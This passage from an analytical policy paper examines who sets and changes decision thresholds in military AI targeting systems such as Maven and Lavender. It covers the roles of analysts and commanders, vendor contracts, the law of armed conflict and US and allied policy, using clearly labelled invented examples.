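- If the clinic opened last month, the No Strike List may not include it yet. The magazine notes that the list can be out of date. An aid group's report might mention the clinic, but only a user who has added that source will see it.
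- Running the same search three times returns the same answer three times, unless somebody has updated the data in between. A higher number of checks can therefore look more careful without adding any evidence.

Leaving these choices to the user makes sense because the vendor doesn't know which weapon the unit will use, and a sensible radius for a small missile is much too short for a large bomb. But a commander who is told only that the check found nothing can't tell how much was checked. Keeping one list mandatory is a useful compromise. A higher headquarters could likewise set a minimum radius for each weapon and let units search more widely.

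Units may also be able to create new settings. According to Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, Maven has a tool that lets users build and release functions based on language models without writing code. A staff officer could presumably use it to sort reports by urgency, which would create a threshold that no outside tester has seen.

### The analyst's filter

The analyst sees the video behind a flag, which often no one later in the process has time to watch. Analysts can confirm or reject labels and choose which types of data appear on their screens. In a March 2026 demonstration of Maven reported by DefenseScoop, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, showed how a few clicks turn an item on the map into a detection that enters the targeting workflow.

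On the invented road, an analyst who sets a display filter to hide everything below 0.90 because the screen is too crowded goes from 64 boxes to 20 and loses sight of six launchers. If nobody else is watching that road, the filter has the same effect as raising the threshold, except that no one approved it and the next shift may not know about it. Analysts can reasonably answer for the clips they watched, but hardly for vehicles that a colleague's filter removed.

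Palantir's targeting software can detect signs of civilians near a target. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, users confirm or reject these detections, which can then feed into the collateral checks. An analyst who rejects a correct detection may remove the only evidence that civilians are there.

### The commander's tolerance for risk

Commanders know the recommendation, the mission and how little time they have, but they rarely see the model's error rates. They can refuse a strike or demand better evidence, and they are accountable for the result in a way that nobody earlier in the chain is.

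The standards for approving a target can matter far more than any software setting. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in 2015, during operations against Islamic State in Syria, approval could take more than 45 days. He blamed restrictions imposed on the planners, which put some targets off limits without "100 percent certainty of zero collateral damage". Under the cost rule, that is a threshold of 1, and a better vision model would have made little difference while it stood. Deptula thinks such rules also lead to deaths, and cites a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar that American forces passed up early in the Afghan war.

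Commanders usually express their tolerance for risk in words, such as "we can accept more risk tonight", rather than as a number like 0.80, so somebody has to translate it into settings. *Expediting the targeting process responsibly using artificial intelligence* (Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, 2022) proposes a software controller to do this. The controller uses the algorithm's confidence at each stage of targeting and the commander's current tolerance for risk to work out which stages the AI may speed up and which need explicit human verification. Only humans may verify and authorise the final fire mission.

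The controller uses *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement such as "confidence is high" can be partly true. A simplified version with invented numbers shows what this does to the truck that scored 0.84:

1. "Confidence is high" is 0% true at a score of 0.70 and 100% true at 0.90, and rises evenly in between. For this truck it is 70% true.
2. The commander sets risk tolerance to 7 on a ten-point dial, so "tolerance is high" is also 70% true.
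3. The software may skip the human check if confidence is high *and* tolerance is high. Fuzzy logic has more than one standard way to calculate "and". Taking the smaller of the two values gives 70%, while multiplying them gives 49%.
4. If the result is at least 50%, the software skips the check.

So nobody checks the truck if the programmer chose the smaller value, but somebody does if the programmer chose multiplication. The commander set the same tolerance in both cases and has probably never heard of the difference. With the smaller-value method, the dial has only two effects. At every setting from 5 upwards the software skips the check for scores of 0.80 or more, and below 5 it never skips a check, so turning the dial from 5 to 9 changes nothing.

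A design like this has advantages over a spoken order because it applies the same rule at any hour and, if the software logs the setting, investigators can reconstruct it later. But it depends on calibrated scores, which the invented road doesn't have. There, vehicles scoring between 0.80 and 0.90 would start to escape human checks, and most of them are ordinary trucks. A single dial also doesn't specify whose risk it measures. A commander who accepts more danger to his own troops to spare a town would need the opposite setting from one who accepts more danger to the town to protect his troops.

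### What the contract has to settle

Whether any of these people can read or change a threshold depends partly on the contract. Public accounts of the Maven contracts give a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to DefenseScoop, but not the terms on thresholds. Official descriptions of who owns the system don't help much. The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* relays a Marine Corps message that calls it government-owned and contractor-operated, with data and interfaces that belong to the Defense Department. Stanley has called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product". Owning the data doesn't by itself entitle anyone to read or change a threshold.

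To know what it is accepting, the buyer needs a list of every adjustable value with its default. It also needs the right to change those values without losing technical support, since few units will change them if they would get no help when the system breaks. The buyer needs notice of updates just as much. Suppose an update raises vehicles' scores without changing their ranking, so that a vehicle that used to get 0.60 now gets 0.80. The vendor can truthfully report that the model ranks vehicles as well as before, but with the threshold still at 0.80, the unit now gets 133 flags a day instead of 64, and false positives rise from 48 to 114.

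Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, call this kind of problem "version drift". They want states to control when updates happen and to have the right to keep or return to an old version. They would also put confidence limits and escalation thresholds in a separate, state-owned software layer, so that the state could replace one supplier's model with another's. Their argument is conceptual, without experiments, and they keep the inner workings of their framework secret, but their advice on versions is still sensible. The separate layer solves less than it seems to, because the state in the example above could own the 0.80 threshold while the vendor still controlled the scale it is measured on.

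There is a reasonable case for leaving more to the vendor. Its engineers know which settings interact, and they have tested combinations that a unit could break by changing one value. A unit that confirms a handful of launchers a month has too few cases to measure its own miss rate, just as seven couriers were too few to establish SKYNET's. If every brigade picks its own cut-off, the same yellow box represents different levels of evidence in neighbouring sectors. A customer who refuses updates keeps the old scores, but also the old errors and security holes.

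These are good reasons to let the vendor measure errors and recommend a range of settings. They don't show that the vendor should choose within that range, because that choice depends on the cost ratio.

The best-known contract dispute around Maven was about permitted uses rather than thresholds. Anthropic, whose Claude models have powered Maven's language functions, refused to accept "any lawful use" of Claude or to drop earlier terms restricting its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from Claude within six months, as CSIS recounts. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Replacing a model raises the same problem as updating one, because units need to retest any setting they tuned to the old model's answers.

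### Using a partner's system

Allies often have the least control over the threshold. The Cove argues that Australian commanders deployed with a partner in practice follow the standard the partner has built into the targeting tool, but still answer to Australian law. In its scenario, a commander with ninety seconds to decide has to ask a legal officer whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own.

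Such a commander can apply a higher threshold than the partner's but not a lower one. If the partner's threshold on the invented road is 0.80, an ally that wants 0.90 can disregard 44 of the 64 flags. An ally that wants 0.60, perhaps because its troops are within range of the rockets, can't recover the other 69 vehicles, since the partner's system never flagged them.

The Cove suggests procedures that a unit could adopt without changing the partner's software. The operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and any warning about its data, and the commander would acknowledge each before authorising. A second officer would have to agree to strikes above a limit that the unit sets. The unit would also flag recommendations from a partner's model or a recently updated one, document them more fully and review them later. This would at least expose a change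 of model, but the commander still wouldn't know how often a score of 0.94 is wrong. The ally therefore needs the partner's error figures before it deploys.

A country can also buy its own copy of the software. In November 2026 Poland agreed to pay about $300 million over five years for Maven. According to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*, Poland's defence minister said the Polish military would have exclusive possession of all keys, servers and information. The ministry also says Palantir will have no remote control of the system, according to VietNamNet's *Ba Lan đặt cược vào công nghệ AI chiến trường của Mỹ*. If so, the company can't quietly change a threshold from abroad. Polish staff will also have to notice for themselves when a threshold stops working well, because Palantir won't be able to see it. Neither statement covers who chooses the defaults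 in the software Poland receives.

### A proposed division of roles

The table below is a proposal and does not describe any country's current rules. Under it, the people with the relevant evidence propose a threshold, and someone who is accountable for the resulting errors approves it. "Tested range" means the settings for which testers have measured error rates on realistic cases. The operational command is the headquarters responsible for the whole campaign.

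| Kind of threshold | Who proposes | Who approves | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor filter, such as a minimum speed | Vendor, with testers' figures | Operational command, after technical advice from the programme office | Every unit and ally that uses the sensor's data |
| Classification criterion, such as a table of allegiances | Intelligence staff | Operational command, after legal advice | Analysts, programme office, allies |
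| Cut-off on an object's score | Unit, within the tested range | Commander who answers for the strikes; operational command if outside the range | Analysts, testers, vendor |
| Cut-off on a person's score | Intelligence staff, with testers' figures | Operational command, after legal advice | Analysts, approving commanders, allies |
| Weights and advance estimates of the base rate | Analysts and testers together | Head of intelligence at the operational command | Units that use the scores, vendor |
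| Limit on the age of data | Intelligence staff | Operational command | Everyone who nominates or approves targets |
| Trigger for human review, including a risk-tolerance dial | Unit commander | Next higher commander | Analysts, legal adviser, testers |
| Radius, data sets and number of collateral checks | Targeting staff, for each weapon | Commander who approves the strike, above a minimum from the operational command | Legal adviser, participating allies |
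| Display filter that hides flagged items | Analyst | Shift supervisor | Next shift, anyone who relies on that analyst's watch |
| Existing threshold after a model update | Vendor, with new error figures | Programme office for the update; the threshold's original approver for the value | All users, including allies |

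## What law and military policy require of a threshold

The law of armed conflict does not mention decision thresholds. Its main treaty on attacks, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), places its duties on people who plan, decide on or carry out attacks. Military policies are newer, but they mostly regulate whole systems rather than their settings. The question for each rule is whether it requires anyone to set, record, justify or re-approve a threshold.

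### Duties in an attack

The Protocol contains these relevant duties:

- Distinction: forces may attack combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives, but nobody and nothing else.
- Doubt: under Article 50(1), if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship.
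- Precautions: under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that it isn't one.
- Weapons review: under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

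The principle of distinction limits which categories the software may search for, so it applies before anyone chooses a threshold. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that members of a non-state armed group lose civilian protection only if their continuous function is to fight. The United States considers that too narrow. On the ICRC's view, a group's cook is a civilian even if software correctly scores him as a member. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would not solve this problem, because the score would still measure whether he belongs to the group rather than whether his function is to fight.

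Article 57 comes closest to regulating a threshold. Suppose testers have measured that half the flags on the invented road are wrong, and a commander orders strikes on flags without asking for that figure. He can hardly claim to have done everything feasible to verify his targets. In practice, then, the article requires commanders to know roughly what a flag is worth. It doesn't require anyone to write the threshold down, and it addresses the people who plan or decide on attacks, who are often not the people who chose the setting. An engineer who picked 0.60 two years earlier did neither. (A more general duty in the same article, to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, could plausibly cover intelligence staff, but probably not a company's engineers.)

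The word "feasible" is also hard to apply. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it defined "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time. But thresholds help to create those circumstances. A headquarters that lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.60 gets 133 flags a day instead of 20. If its analysts then have no time to watch the clips, it would be odd to accept that as an excuse, since the headquarters caused the shortage.

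### Which states the rules bind

More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, including Britain, Australia, Poland, Ukraine and Russia. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Customary law also binds these three, and the United States accepts that distinction and feasible precautions are part of it. The rule on doubt is more contentious. Until 2023 the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. A revision in July 2023 instructed American forces to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

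The revision brought the United States closer to the Protocol, but the manual doesn't specify how strongly the information has to point to a military objective. Britain narrowed the rule when it ratified the Protocol, declaring that Article 50(1) applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the information reasonably available, and that the rule does not override his duty to protect his troops. Two allies looking at the same score of 0.84 for the truck could therefore disagree about both what the law requires and how to classify the truck.

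### Can doubt be a number?

Hardly anyone reads the rule as barring an attack whenever there is any doubt at all, which would mean a threshold of 1 and rule out nearly every attack. Two standards from 2003 are based on reasonableness instead, and neither specifies a percentage. In its *Galić* judgment, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered whether it was reasonable, on the information available to the attacker, to believe that the person was a combatant. American rules of engagement for the invasion of Iraq required "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate.

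Software can't apply the word "reasonable", so somebody has to turn it into a numerical setting. Comparing the harm of the two possible errors gives at least a lower limit. On a calibrated scale, setting the threshold at 0.5 means treating killing a civilian and missing a fighter as equally bad, and a presumption of civilian status makes little sense if the two errors count the same. The threshold for a strike therefore has to be above 0.5, probably well above. A number also lets a legal adviser compare what the unit accepts with what testers measured.

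Lawyers have good reasons to resist setting one percentage for how sure an attacker must be. The legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss argued in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) that the required certainty depends on the circumstances. A single percentage would be too strict for a crew with seconds to judge an incoming missile or too lax for a team that has watched a house for a week. Even judges who regularly apply a legal standard can disagree about the percentage it implies. When C.M.A. McCauliff surveyed American federal judges for a 1982 article, their figures for "beyond reasonable doubt" averaged about 90% but varied widely.

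A deeper objection is that a probability can meet a threshold without any evidence about the individual case. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The chance that a randomly chosen spectator sneaked in is 50.1%, but most people think it would be wrong for a court to make him pay on that basis, since none of the evidence is about him. Similarly, suppose a reliable source says that 95 of the 100 trucks at a depot are launchers. Each truck has a 95% chance of being a launcher, which meets the threshold if a false positive counts 19 times as much as a miss. Meeting the threshold doesn't remove the duty under Article 57 to make further feasible checks, so if a drone could look at each truck before the strike, somebody has to look.

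Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, two scholars of international law, argued in a 2016 chapter on autonomous weapons that a good error rate over many cases can't satisfy a duty owed in each one. In their view, people who use lethal force owe it to each potential target to exercise discretion in that person's case, and rules that programmers fix in advance don't meet that duty.

Armed forces have always relied on averages. A missile that misses its aim point one time in twenty may be lawful, and an officer may act on a source who has been right nine times out of ten. It is hard to see why a measured error rate should make evidence worse. But a classifier's error rate affects the officer's judgement about whether to attack a target, and the rules on doubt and verification apply to that judgement. A missile's miss rate concerns a later question, whether the missile lands where the officer intended.

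The most defensible position seems to be that an error rate is evidence about whether relying on a flag is reasonable, and that commanders have a duty in each case to make whatever further checks are feasible. A strike that goes wrong after all such checks may still be lawful. But a commander who knows that one flag in twenty is wrong, and who skips a two-minute check that would reveal which, has failed in his duty in all twenty cases. Reports that Israeli officers accepted a known error rate for Lavender raise this problem. The problem gets worse as the number of strikes grows. If a campaign made 340 strikes a day and every target exactly met a 95% standard, about 17 targets would be wrong each day, and no rule limits that total.

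### Is targeting software a weapon?

Article 36 and its national equivalents apply to weapons, means and methods of warfare. The main argument for excluding software that draws boxes on a screen is that it destroys nothing. The argument for including it is that a "method" of warfare covers how forces use their weapons, which a system that produces the target list largely determines. The treaty doesn't settle the matter, and there is little state practice to consult because few countries are known to review weapons systematically. The United States has done so as a matter of policy since the 1970s, although it isn't bound by the article.

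If the software does get a review, a later change of threshold raises the question of whether it needs another. The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews advises states to review a weapon again if they modify it after approval. Lowering the threshold on the invented road from 0.90 to 0.60 changes no code, but it cuts precision from 50% to 14%. A lawyer who approved the system based on the first figure would presumably want to know about the second, but Article 36 does not require the unit to tell her.

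US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, while a semi-autonomous one engages only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, unless the Pentagon grants a waiver for urgent military need. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a full-page flowchart and a working group to guide programmes through the approval process, but imposed no major new limits.

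Maven falls largely outside this scheme. The directive allows semi-autonomous weapons to find targets and cue them to an operator, and its testing requirements cover that function. But Maven supports many weapons without being one itself, and a person formally selects the target. According to Just Security, it is unclear how the directive would classify AI that proposes courses of action to commanders. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would resolve this by treating the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system. Weapons reviews could then cover the thresholds on the invented road, but they would also cover a lot of ordinary software, including maps and message-sorting tools, and reviewers who had to approve every update would soon fall behind. A narrower rule could cover only software whose flags may lead to a strike without new evidence from another source.

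Some settings matter under the directive because they can change whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous. Just Security describes the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision. Removing that confirmation step would make the weapon autonomous without any change to the airframe.

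A recognition threshold can have a similar effect. In another of Just Security's examples, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a particular formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier, but the formation scatters before the swarm arrives. It is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks in the area. If they may, the software's threshold determines which vehicles count as part of the group the operator selected, and lowering it enlarges that group.

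The directive requires renewed testing of the weapons it covers if they change after their operational test. A large enough change in a weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment can also require new senior approval. This is the closest thing to a re-approval rule for thresholds in American weapons policy. Outsiders have little chance of seeing how officials apply it. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive also doesn't bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has flown its own armed drones.

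### The overdue update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum also reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements. Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how the new version would guard against harm from targeting recommendations made by decision-support systems. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version had been publicly reported by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. The yearly review covers the directive, not the systems or their settings.

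Targeting doctrine changed faster. The Pentagon revised its joint targeting manual in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision looks ahead to systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for decisions made with AI, but doesn't supply any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing practice, but CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision of the autonomous weapons policy, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in the department's policy.

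### What counts as the same configuration?

The most relevant recent American wording on changed settings is in a memo on counter-drone systems, which Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 to speed up approvals. According to the Pentagon's announcement, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a system that has passed a weapons safety review doesn't need a second one while its "configuration and use case" stay the same, unless a material change brings a new risk. In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the department had issued a corrected copy, so details of the wording may have changed.

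The announcement doesn't define "configuration", and the definition matters because operators can change a threshold in seconds. Suppose a base's radar ignores anything slower than 20 metres per second, and the commander lowers the limit to 5 so that the radar will show hovering drones. It now shows birds as well. If "configuration" means the hardware and the software version, it hasn't changed and the old review stands. If it includes adjustable values, somebody has to ask whether the change is material.

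According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, non-weapons such as passive sensors will not face extensive review. A light review makes sense for a microphone on a pole, but it may never examine the filters in other sensors, such as the minimum speed in the truck example.

Other parts of the memo would suit a policy on thresholds. Every approval hurdle must have a named owner and a deadline, and anyone who refuses a request must sign a written explanation. Approvers can issue time-limited approvals when testing suggests that the risk is low or manageable. The department has accepted that owners, written reasons and expiry dates are workable, but it requires the owners and reasons for obstacles to fielding. Public accounts of the memo include no similar duty to explain why a radar's filter is set at 5.

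The memo also requires approvers to use other services' test results and approvals when commanders face the same threat. This saves repeated work, and a radar's ability to detect a drone probably doesn't depend on which service owns it. But the share of alarms that are false depends on the location. A radar at a base beside a bird reserve or a civilian airfield can have much lower precision than one at a desert base, even if the same drones fly over both.

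### Who checks the performance?

General American rules on AI are weaker than those on weapons. In 2021 the Pentagon issued six "Responsible AI" tenets, which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed them. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said of the tenets in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026): "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". The GAO surveyed ten officials, each from a different AI project. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, but four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use.

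Ten projects out of more than 300 can't show how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The answer about monitoring is still worrying for thresholds, because the soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps caught their weather problem by watching the algorithm's performance.

The office that promotes the tenets had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials told the GAO they were unlikely to hire more. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) reports that 29 of the 64 measures in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April, and that its coordinating council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

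Formal operational testing has shrunk too. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to get an independent view of whether weapons work under realistic conditions. In May 2025, Hegseth cut its staff from 94 people to 46, on the grounds that much of its work duplicated what others did. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operational testing continues because each service has its own test agency, but the cuts leave fewer people outside the services to ask why a unit runs a system at a threshold of 0.60 when testers tried it at 0.80.

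A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires teams that use AI to write software to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test it, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction is meant to make AI-written code traceable, and it doesn't list thresholds among the required records. But a team that keeps these records could also record a threshold with little extra effort.

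Britain and Australia are party to the Protocol, so Article 36 binds both. Britain also has JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024 on dependable AI. It applies to AI across the department, whether or not the software belongs to a weapon, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether something like Maven is a weapon, which is a difficulty under American policy. Each major part of the department appoints a senior officer responsible for AI. That officer still has to recognise that changing a threshold changes the system's risk, and a unit that lowers a threshold for one night may not think of it as changing the system.

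Australia, which has had a Defence AI policy since March 2026, described its general approach in a 2019 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The paper presented control as a series of layers, from design and testing through rules of engagement to evaluation after use, so that control does not depend on a single moment of human approval. This approach suits thresholds well because different people affect them at different stages, but it also makes it easy for the people at each layer to assume that someone at another layer has checked the number.

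### Proposals before Congress and in Geneva

The most specific legal proposal of 2026 is in the US Senate's draft of the annual defence authorisation bill, which the Armed Services Committee finished in June. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would require the systems it covers to let operators supervise and stop them, give controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of "target selection data and logic". It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and make the test office responsible for checking that systems work as expected in realistic conditions.

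A decision threshold is part of the logic by which software selects a target, so the bill could become the first American statute to require a record of one. But a record of the logic could state only that the system "flags high-confidence detections", which would be true at a threshold of 0.60 or 0.90. To prevent this, the bill would need to require the threshold values, the dates they changed and the names of the people who changed them. Even then, nobody would have to justify the choice of threshold. The bill would also give the test office a large new job in the year the Pentagon asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

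Section 917 of the same draft would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command would know its systems well and could test new settings quickly, but it would also be judging products that it wanted to field.

None of this was law by early December. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported in mid-November that disputes over the defence budget and military action against Iran were delaying agreement between the Senate and the House of Representatives on a joint text. Democrats had by then won control of both chambers, starting in January. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that support for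 the new command looked weak. The provisions on records and testing are in separate sections, so they could still pass if the command were dropped.

International rules are further off. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries pushed to adopt binding rules on autonomous weapons quickly, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. Decisions there need the consent of every member state, and the delegates settled for two more years of work on proposals that may be voluntary. The ICRC wants a ban on using autonomous weapons against people. Even that would not affect most of the thresholds described here, because a list of people scored by software and approved by an officer is not an autonomous weapon.

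## Changing a threshold during operations: Lavender and the NORAD radar filters

Hardly any of these rules apply when somebody changes a threshold during an operation. Two such changes have become public in some detail. Unnamed officers described the change to Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people in Gaza. The general in charge explained the change to radar filters in North America to reporters.

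### What the officers said

In April 2024 two Israeli sister publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published an investigation of Lavender. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and worked with AI-generated targets. They described the system roughly like this:

1. Developers trained a model on data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
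2. The model searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for similar characteristics. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
3. Anyone with a high enough score became a potential target.

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army attacked people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and intelligence staff had to build a case against each one. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided that any member of Hamas's armed wing could be attacked at home. A list that used to contain a few dozen names now needed tens of thousands, including junior members whom Israel hadn't routinely tracked.

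At first Lavender was only an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its names by hand. They found that it had identified Hamas affiliation correctly in 90% of cases, and the army approved its general use. From then on, the sources said, officers had to treat a flag much like an order, and they checked little beyond whether the target was a man. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people.

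Some of these claims have much better support than others:

| Claim | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| An Israeli intelligence unit ranked people and set a threshold | The unit's commander, in a 2023 lecture about an unnamed system first used in May 2021 |
| The army approved Lavender after a sample showed 90% accuracy | Unnamed officers, who gave no exact sample size |
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four unnamed officers |
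| Officers attacked at a lower threshold on days without targets | One unnamed senior officer, "B." |
| The training data included civil defence workers | One unnamed person who worked with the data science team |

Only the lecture comes from an official speaking in his own role. "Col. Yoav", who commanded the data science and AI centre of the intelligence unit 8200, said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". +972 added in brackets that he meant the threshold for attacking a target. The colonel stressed that people make the decisions.

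The Israeli military rejects the officers' account. It told +972 that it doesn't use AI to incriminate people, that its systems only assist officers, and that an analyst must independently verify every target. It also denied that the kill list exists. It told the Guardian, with which +972 had shared its material (Fortune, 2024), that the system was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. A database doesn't need a threshold, so this answer is hard to reconcile with the lecture if the colonel was describing Lavender or a forerunner. But nothing he said contradicts the claim that analysts examined each target afterwards.

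Nobody has published the threshold's value, and no later public account seems to have confirmed or refuted what B. said about lowering it. The rest of this discussion of Lavender therefore depends on the officers' account being right.

### What the sample could show

Several hundred names is a reasonable sample size. If staff checked 300 names and found 270 correct, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300), or about 1.7 percentage points. The 95% interval is roughly two standard errors each way, or about 87% to 93%. On a list of 37,000 names, that means between 2,600 and 4,800 people wrongly marked. Checking 600 names would have narrowed the interval only to 88% to 92%.

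So random variation was a fairly minor problem. The interval applies only to the names from which staff drew the sample, at the threshold in use that day and under the definition the checkers applied. It also depends on the checkers being right. They worked from intelligence files, and if a file attributed a phone to the wrong man, the checker could make the same mistake as the model and count the result as a success.

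The test also measured only precision, not how many militants Lavender missed. To estimate that number, an army would need a different sample, drawn from people with low scores.

A threshold can start flagging different people even if no one changes it. One source told +972 that in war Palestinians change phones all the time, lose them or give them to relatives. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, which describes a similar machine without naming Lavender, lists frequent changes of phone and address among the characteristics that could raise a person's score. By the end of October 2023, more than half of Gaza's population had fled their homes. +972 doesn't establish that Lavender used such characteristics, but if it did, it would have rated families fleeing the bombing as more likely to be militants. A precision figure from the second week of the war might no longer have been accurate by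 the sixth.

### What counts as an operative

The officers reported the sample's result as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas". B. took it to mean that the other 10% were not members of the military wing at all. The two claims differ because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers, clerks and rescue workers.

Suppose the 300 names in the sample consisted of 240 fighters, 30 police officers and civil defence workers, and 30 people with no connection to Hamas. If an "operative" is anyone who works for Hamas, 270 names are correct and the system is 90% accurate. If an operative is a fighter, only 240 are correct and the system is 80% accurate, with the same names and scores. An officer who hears "90%" and assumes it refers to fighters would expect 30 errors in the sample when there are 60.

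A broad definition also affects the model before anyone tests it. The person who worked with the data science team said that the developers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Because of their work, rescue workers' phone records show calls at all hours and movement towards places that have just been bombed. A model that learns to associate this pattern with Hamas will give higher scores to other people who share it, such as ambulance drivers, whether or not they have any connection to Hamas.

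If the people who check the sample use the same loose definition, they will mark each flagged rescue worker as correct. The test will reveal the error only if somebody writes down a definition beforehand and has the checkers apply it without seeing how the developers labelled their data.

B. said the army also used a broader definition at times during the war, which led Lavender to flag police officers and civil defence workers as well. Broadening the definition and lowering the threshold both make the list longer, so someone who sees only the number of names can't tell which change was made. Staff need to check the added names after a change of threshold, but the whole list again after a change of definition.

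### Names below the tested threshold

B. told +972, "In a day without targets, we attacked at a lower threshold." He said the number of names changed all the time because it depended on where the army set the threshold.

The sample of several hundred says very little about names below the threshold that applied when staff drew it. What matters there is *marginal precision*, the share of correct flags among the cases that a change of threshold adds. If the scores are any good, those cases are weaker than the ones already on the list. The figures below are invented, because no public source gives precision by score:

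| Score | Names | Correct | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 100 | 15,000 | 14,250 | 750 | 95% |
| 80 to 89 | 5,000 | 3,750 | 1,250 | 75% |
| **All names at the tested threshold of 80** | **20,000** | **18,000** | **2,000** | **90%** |
| 70 to 79 | 17,000 | 10,200 | 6,800 | 60% |
| **All names at the new threshold of 70** | **37,000** | **28,200** | **8,800** | **76%** |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 nearly doubles the list and more than quadruples the number of people wrongly marked. An officer who still relied on the old test would expect 3,700 errors among the 37,000 names, but there would be 8,800.

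The overall figure of 76% also overstates the accuracy of the names added by lowering the threshold. A commander who lowers it is adding 17,000 names to the 20,000 already there, and four in ten of the added names are wrong. By the cost rule, adding them as a group makes sense only if marking the wrong person is at most one and a half times as bad as missing an operative. Some of the names just above 70 could well be more likely wrong than right.

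The average hides weak cases even at the original threshold. In the table, names scoring between 80 and 89 are only 75% correct, though the list as a whole passed its test at 90%. If staff had reported the sample by score band, the commander could have seen how quickly precision was falling before he decided whether to lower the threshold.

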